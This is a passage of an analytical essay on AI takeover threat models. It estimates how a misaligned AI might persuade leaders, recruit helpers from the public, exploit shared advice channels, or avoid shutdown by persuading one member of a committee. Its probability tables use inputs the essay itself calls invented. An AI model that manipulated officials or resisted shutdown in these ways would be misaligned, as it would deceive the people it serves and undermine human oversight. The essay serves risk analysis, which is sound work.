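One commenter compared AI advisers to biased human experts, and Rushing replied that AI would reach more leaders and do more of their thinking. The two turned out to be picturing different systems. The commenter usually thinks about systems like Agent-3 and Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, and took Rushing to mean systems between Agent-4 and the much stronger Agent-5.

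Rushing also conceded part of the point and wasn't sure the system would need to be especially good at persuasion. Much of its influence would come from being visibly useful and from controlling what people read. The commenter preferred to describe the problem as one of building advisers that leaders can safely trust.

The two ended up roughly agreeing on what would happen. A company that tested only how well its model changes people's opinions would miss the danger, whether forecasters call it persuasion or deference.

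Human advisers have also done more damage than the comparison suggests. Before the 1961 coup in South Korea, the army's chief of staff had to mislead the prime minister only once about Park Chung Hee's plot. This is only one case, and the chief of staff commanded soldiers as well as advising the prime minister.

The commenter also asked what catastrophic decisions an AI system would talk leaders into that human advisers wouldn't have already. Rushing had no particular guess, but suggested that many individually harmless decisions could be catastrophic together, or that a few important ones, such as firing a key adviser, could make things much worse. This is the weakest part of the argument, because without knowing which decisions a takeover needs, we can't say how many officials a system would have to mislead or how suspicious they would be. Levy and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation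 FAR.AI, surveyed eight researchers in 2026 who disagreed about which cases were riskiest, largely because they disagreed about how well persuasion would work.

Principal-agent theory is economists' standard way to think about advisers who know more than the people they advise. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) applies it to politicians who use AI. The politician is the principal, who hands over work, and the AI system is the agent. The agent has information the principal lacks, its training may have given it biases she doesn't share, and she has trouble telling which of several competing systems is best. The researchers gave AI models real bills from the Romanian Senate and compared their output with the official explanations of those bills. Such a test can expose an incompetent adviser, but it would probably miss a very capable one that lies once in a thousand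 answers.

### Do officials change their minds?

Experiments on AI persuasion have mostly used online volunteers, but economists have tested how people in office respond to evidence. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with Brazil's national association of municipalities. Brazilian mayors are useful to study because voters elect them directly and each holds a lot of power, as many heads of state do.

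In one experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would help children in their municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of one real study, chosen at random. The officials could pay with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates part of the way towards it, and moved them further when the study was larger. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. The researchers found little sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their beliefs, though the experiment couldn't measure this very precisely.

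These results suggest that officials are curious and reasonably open to evidence, which also makes them easier to mislead. The researchers chose each study at random, but an adviser could push a mayor's estimate up or down without saying anything false by choosing the study with the largest or smallest effect.

The other experiment measured what governments did. It covered 1,818 mayors attending a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them to a 45-minute talk on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and about 38% of those invited, or 334 mayors, came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipalities sent such letters. In the group without invitations, 32% did, and attending the talk raised the probability by 10 percentage points. The talk therefore led roughly 33 municipalities to adopt the letters.

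Chatbots also shift volunteers' opinions by about ten points, but here the ten points were a change in policy that was visible more than a year later. In the experiments comparing AI with human experts, the AI's effect on opinions mostly disappeared within ten months. A decision can last longer than the belief behind it. For example, a town hall that has started sending letters may keep sending them after the mayor has forgotten the talk. An AI system that needed a leader's signature would likewise benefit if the decision outlasted the leader's belief.

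The mayors were also much easier to reach than the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement, but they were already at a convention, and the invitation came from a project run with their own association.

The letters were cheap, easy to send and already common, so the experiment is weak evidence about decisions that would reduce a mayor's power. The talk was also accurate, and a trusted organisation had arranged it. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have learned only that such letters existed, and that a plain recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. If it had, the experiment would mostly show that officials follow sources they trust, which Rushing's argument depends on.

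### What leaders already do with AI advice

Evidence on how leaders use AI is mostly anecdotal. In December 2025 President Trump reportedly spent hours using Grok, xAI's chatbot, during a meeting with Elon Musk. According to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), he asked how Venezuelans might react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok reportedly said that many would welcome his downfall. US forces seized Maduro weeks later. No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, and a president has many other sources of advice.

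Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was ingenious after Venezuelan exiles in the United States celebrated. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), his political opponents, repeated this from press reports in a letter demanding that he preserve his exchanges with chatbots. If the account is right, it resembles the first stage of Rushing's story, in which a leader trusts a system more because it seems to have been right. The exiles may not feel the way people in Venezuela do, so their reaction was weak evidence that Grok was right. A leader's trust in an adviser can therefore grow faster than the adviser's record justifies.

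The letter also describes a case in which checking worked. The US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and prepared to intercept it. Officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. Checks don't always catch such errors. When British police banned Israeli fans from a football match, they cited an earlier team visit that AI had made up.

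These were mistakes, and no system was trying to mislead anyone. Officials could also check the ship's cargo. A system trying to mislead them would do better to choose a claim that was harder to check, such as what a foreign leader secretly intended.

AI advice can also reach leaders who don't use chatbots themselves. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) reports that an aide asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech before Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, spoke in Cardiff in November 2026. The government said it hadn't used the suggestions.

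Governments are also encouraging this kind of use. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced in January 2026 that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network and promised to put leading AI models on every classified and unclassified network there. *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister had ordered changes to guidance urging civil servants to limit their use of AI. These moves weaken the objection that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to influence them, though they don't show that officials do whatever AI systems recommend.

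### Why leaders may be harder or easier to move

A leader has defences that a volunteer in an experiment lacks. Her staff read the same documents and may notice what she misses. Her rivals want to catch her mistakes and might use their own AI systems to expose them. Many of her decisions also need the approval of a cabinet, a legislature or a court.

These defences work less well if the AI system has influenced them too. A chief of staff can't correct a misleading summary if he read the same one. Scrutiny may also come too late. The letter to Trump came about ten months after the Grok conversation it concerns. The lawmakers argue that federal law requires the White House to keep such exchanges. Those records would help investigators reconstruct bad advice, but they would be little use if the advice had already helped an AI system take control.

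Other features of the job make leaders easier to mislead. They have too little time for all the decisions they must make, so they rely on summaries. Some are isolated and surrounded by people who are afraid to disagree, so an adviser that seems to want nothing for itself would be especially attractive. They also want to stay in power, and Rushing points out that an AI system could present almost any request as good for a politician's constituents and chances of re-election.

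An assistant that flatters an ambitious leader might make her more reckless, but a recent experiment suggests that flattery doesn't always have this effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people each completed ten decision tasks, some of them after chatting with an AI. The ordinary AI presented its advice in a way that favoured what people were already inclined to do, yet talking to it made their choices less polarised on average. The participants were ordinary people solving standard problems from economics and related fields, so an ambitious minister might react differently. The result is only partly reassuring, because it also shows that an AI can sound sympathetic to someone's view while moving them away from it.

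A leader who already wants more power may not need persuading. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* points out that elected leaders with authoritarian instincts can already override legal limits while business and media elites go along. An AI system could look for such a leader and offer help, as in the scenario about a company head who takes power. In the British petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, and AI persuasion may likewise work mostly on leaders who already want what it proposes.

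### When several people have to agree

The protection that shared authority gives depends on the decision rule. Suppose nine people have a say in whether to give an AI system access to something, and the system has the same independent chance of persuading each of them. The table gives its chance of getting access under four rules.

| Chance of persuading each person | Any one of the nine can approve | One named person decides | A majority must approve | All nine must approve |
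|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 10% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 96% | 30% | 10% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 70% | almost 100% | 70% | 90% | 4% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 90% | 99.9% | 39% |

A majority vote is a strong defence against a weak persuader. A system with a 10% chance of persuading each person has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning the vote. But if its chance with each person is above 50%, a majority is easier to win than one particular leader, because the system can win despite a few refusals. A unanimity rule gives more protection than a single decision-maker at every persuasion probability in the table.

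The 0.002% figure assumes that the nine members decide independently. If they all get their information from the same AI system, they may all believe the same false claim. If they always agreed, a system with a 30% chance of persuading each of them would also have a 30% chance of getting unanimous approval. A system could also get unanimous approval by persuading one member whom the others follow. The members could reduce the risk of sharing a false belief by using systems from different developers.

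Requiring a unanimous vote protects people only when the vote is on giving an AI system more power. If all nine people had to agree to switch the system off, it would need to persuade only one of them to refuse, and a system with a 10% chance of persuading each person would have a 61% chance of staying on. If the committee in *AI 2027* had needed everyone's agreement to keep using Agent-4, any one of the four people who voted against it could have shut it down.

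## One measured effect under different assumptions

Forecasters who agree exactly on how persuasive an AI system is can still disagree about how much that matters for takeover. We can see how large this disagreement can get by keeping the system's ability fixed and changing only the assumptions about the people it deals with.

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of volunteers who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI that beat the elite debaters, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

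Some of the other inputs in this section come from campaigns and experiments, but many are invented, including the ones that affect the results most. The results are illustrations, not probability estimates.

### Recruiting from the public

An AI system that looks for helpers among the public loses people at every step:

*recruits = people contacted × share who engage × share who then act × share not cancelled by opposition*

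Suppose an AI system texts 100 million people. In the campaign that Tadepalli cites from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), 1.7% of voters replied to a chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, using 15% for the second, 1.7 million people reply and 255,000 stay engaged. If one in 1,000 of those 255,000 does what the system asks, it gets 255 recruits. If opponents cancel 90% of its effect, it gets about 26.

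Published accounts of takeover assume that an AI would need anywhere from a few human helpers to tens of millions, so the same number of recruits can be far more than enough in one account and far too few in another.

| Helpers needed | With 255 recruits | With 26 recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 times as many as needed | 5 times as many as needed |
| 500 | About half | About 5% |
| 5 million | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

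If doubling the system's persuasiveness also doubled its recruits, only one case in the table would change from too few helpers to enough. The system would have 510 recruits instead of 255 for a plan that needs 500.

If a plan needs to persuade five million people, greater persuasive skill would not be enough, because only 255,000 people stay engaged. Even if the system persuaded all of the people who stayed engaged, it would have to text about two billion people to reach five million.

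The formula also assumes that recruits don't recruit anyone else. If the change had a tipping point, 255 people in one small town might reach it when 255 people scattered across a continent couldn't.

Reply rates vary a lot between campaigns. In Wisconsin, a chatbot texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of one candidate, and over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That is about 0.9%. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, said that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts.

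At the lowest of these rates, 100 million texts produce about 90,000 long conversations and 90 recruits, and at the highest, two million conversations and 2,000 recruits. The high figures may be too optimistic, since they come from someone selling the service. He also said that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per 100 texts. That fits his other figures if he was counting only the longer exchanges, but otherwise suggests a much lower reply rate.

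The effect of opposition is also uncertain. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the instructions telling a chatbot to persuade them, the chatbot's persuasive effect fell by about half, and they estimated a reduction for all 60 policies they tested. If a warning were the only opposition and reduced recruitment by the same proportion, the system would have about 120 recruits instead of 26.

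The estimate of the share who act could be off by far more than any of these. If helping a takeover were as easy as signing a petition in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, as many as 19.7% of the 255,000 would help, or about 50,000 people. If helping meant committing a serious crime and only one person in a million agreed, the system would probably recruit nobody.

Mass recruitment would work better for requests that look harmless, such as forwarding a parcel, than for ones that reveal the system's goal, because so many conversations would make a plot hard to hide.

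### Winning over a few decision-makers

If the system goes to people with authority instead, the chance of persuading each person matters more than the number it can reach. Call that chance *p*. The result then depends on how many people could say yes and how many have to:

*chance that at least one of n people agrees = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

*chance that k particular people all agree = pᵏ*

Suppose the system has a 5% chance of persuading each person, and their decisions are independent. If any one of 20 people could give it the access it needs, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If three particular people must all agree, the chance is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

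| Who has to agree | 5% chance with each person | 30% chance with each person |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 people | 64% | 99.9% |
| One particular person | 5% | 30% |
| Three particular people | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 37 |

Raising the chance per person from 5% to 30% makes the plan that needs three particular people 216 times as likely to work. It makes the plan that needs any one of 20 people only about 1.6 times as likely to work, because that plan already had good odds.

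Nobody has measured *p* for officials. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives reasons to expect a high value, since an official who has received excellent advice for months has good reason to believe the next piece of advice. The commenter who compared AI systems to human technical advisers would presumably choose a lower value.

Levy and colleagues surveyed researchers, who estimated how much a misaligned AI's persuasion would raise the chance of a bad decision. Their answers ranged from under 5 percentage points to over 30, partly because they assumed different barriers. These figures are increases over the chance with an AI that isn't scheming, so they can't simply replace *p* in the formulas. They do suggest that 5% and 30% aren't absurdly far apart as illustrations.

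### When the chances are not independent

Officials who read the same summaries or had the same security training may all be persuadable or all be resistant. If the 20 always decided the same way, a system with a 5% chance of persuading each person would have a 5% chance of getting access, instead of the 64% it would have if they decided independently. Its chance of persuading three particular people would also be 5%, instead of 1 in 8,000.

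Real officials would probably fall somewhere in between. As another invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole government has come to rely on the AI system. The system's chance of persuading each official is 41% in that case and 1% otherwise. The average is still 5%, but the chance of persuading at least one of 20 officials is now about 26%, and the chance of persuading three particular officials is about 1 in 145.

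A forecaster who assumes independence will therefore overstate the danger when one person's agreement is enough, and understate it when several people must agree.

The officials' decisions can also affect each other, because one who refuses may report the attempt. Suppose the system approaches the 20 officials one at a time, and each refusal has a 10% chance of leading to a report that ends the attempt. If the system has a 5% chance of persuading each official, its chance of persuading at least one falls from 64% to about 33%. If it has a 30% chance with each, the fall is from 99.9% to about 81%. The more persuasive system loses less because it usually meets fewer refusals before it succeeds.

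### When other methods could get the same help

Persuasion adds to the risk only if the system couldn't have got the help some other way. Suppose two forecasters agree that a persuasive system has a 36% chance of getting the help it needs. The first thinks it would have a 30% chance by hiring people alone, so persuasion adds 6 percentage points. The second thinks hiring alone would give it only a 5% chance, so persuasion adds 31 points.

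The two forecasters agree on the 36% but disagree about persuasion. If hiring and persuading are independent alternatives, the first must think that persuasion works about 9% of the time, and the second about 33%. If the second accepted the 9%, persuasion would add only 8 percentage points, and the overall chance would be 13%.

If the system couldn't hire anyone until it had persuaded somebody to give it money, persuasion would account for all 36 points.

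### Three views of the same system

The table shows four forecasters with different assumptions about the same AI system. It treats persuasion and the other methods as independent alternatives, so persuasion adds its own chance of working multiplied by the chance that the other methods fail. The inputs are still invented, and the last column shows the added chance of getting one kind of help, not of a takeover.

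| View | Who must agree | Persuasion works | Other methods work | Persuasion adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion decides the outcome | Any one of 20 people, 30% each | 99.9% | 5% | 95 points |
| Persuasion helps a system that has other strengths | Any one of 20 people, 5% each | 64% | 70% | 19 points |
| Persuasion adds little because it is weak | Three particular people, 5% each | 0.01% | 5% | 0.01 points |
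| Persuasion adds little because it is redundant | Any one of 20 people, 30% each | 99.9% | 99% | 1 point |

One forecaster thinks persuasion decides whether an AI takeover succeeds and another thinks it is redundant, but they agree completely about how well persuasion works. They disagree about what an AI could do through hacking, robots and money, and an experiment on persuasion couldn't change either one's mind about that.

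The 19 points for the second view leave out whatever persuasion adds by speeding up the takeover.

One writer can hold two of these views at once. *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI system could gain power by backing chosen humans, but its writer doesn't expect a takeover to happen this way because there are probably far quicker paths. On this view, persuasion could be enough for an AI to take over, but it adds little to the chance of a takeover.

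### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the 255 recruits and changes one input at a time. The last input is the system's skill, which has been fixed until now. That row shows how many people the system would recruit if it were only as persuasive as the least successful human group in the debating study, which converted half as many opponents as the AI, and if recruits fell in proportion.

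| Input | Range | Recruits | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who act | 1 in a million to 19.7% | 0.26 to 50,000 | About 200,000 |
| People contacted | 1 million to 1 billion | 2.6 to 2,550 | 1,000 |
| Share who engage | 0.09% to 2% | 90 to 2,000 | 22 |
| Share not cancelled by opposition | 10% to 100% | 26 to 255 | 10 |
| Persuasive skill | Least successful human group to AI | 128 to 255 | 2 |

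The number of helpers a takeover needs matters even more, since 5 million is a million times as many as 5. When the system is trying to persuade decision-makers, the rule about who must agree matters most. If it has a 5% chance of persuading each person, it is about 5,000 times as likely to persuade at least one of 20 people as to persuade all of three particular people.

This ranking depends on the range assumed for each factor. The share who act comes first partly because nobody has measured it for risky requests, so almost any figure is possible. If researchers showed it was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, it could change the result at most tenfold, about the same as opposition. Persuasive skill would still come last, but its range would be much wider if future systems became several times as persuasive as today's.

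### Why a better effect size would not settle the dispute

Estimates of AI's persuasive effect have already changed a good deal, which shows how little we can conclude about takeover risk from them alone. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would change 57,000 votes. A chatbot had raised support for lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 points, and they based their estimate on the roughly 5 points that remained a month later. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots raised support for the same policy by 20.3 points.

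If the lasting effect grew in proportion, it would now be about 8 points, and the campaign would change about 90,000 votes. But if the chatbots were no better than in 2025 and 10% of people started a conversation instead of 0.9%, the campaign would change 650,000 votes.

Specialists also disagree about how much of an effect survives outside an experiment. In 2025, Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts this about video advertisements, and their answers ranged from 1% to 60%. A lasting effect of 5 points in an experiment could shrink to anywhere from 0.05 to 3 points in a real campaign. The range for chatbots might be narrower or wider, but a more precise experiment wouldn't narrow it much.

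The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that AI was most persuasive in long conversations full of information, and that it is unclear how far people would have these voluntarily. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies in the petition experiments. These raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, so the best was only about 1.5 times as effective as the worst. They suspect that the main difficulty is getting people to engage at all. Changes in opinion also didn't predict who would sign, so even a perfect measurement of opinion change wouldn't give the share of people who act.

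An average effect doesn't determine the chance of persuading a particular official either. Suppose each of 20 officials will approve a request once her agreement with it reaches 50 on a 100-point scale, and the AI system raises each official's agreement by 10 points. It persuades two officials if two start at 45 and the rest at 20, but none if all 20 start at 20.
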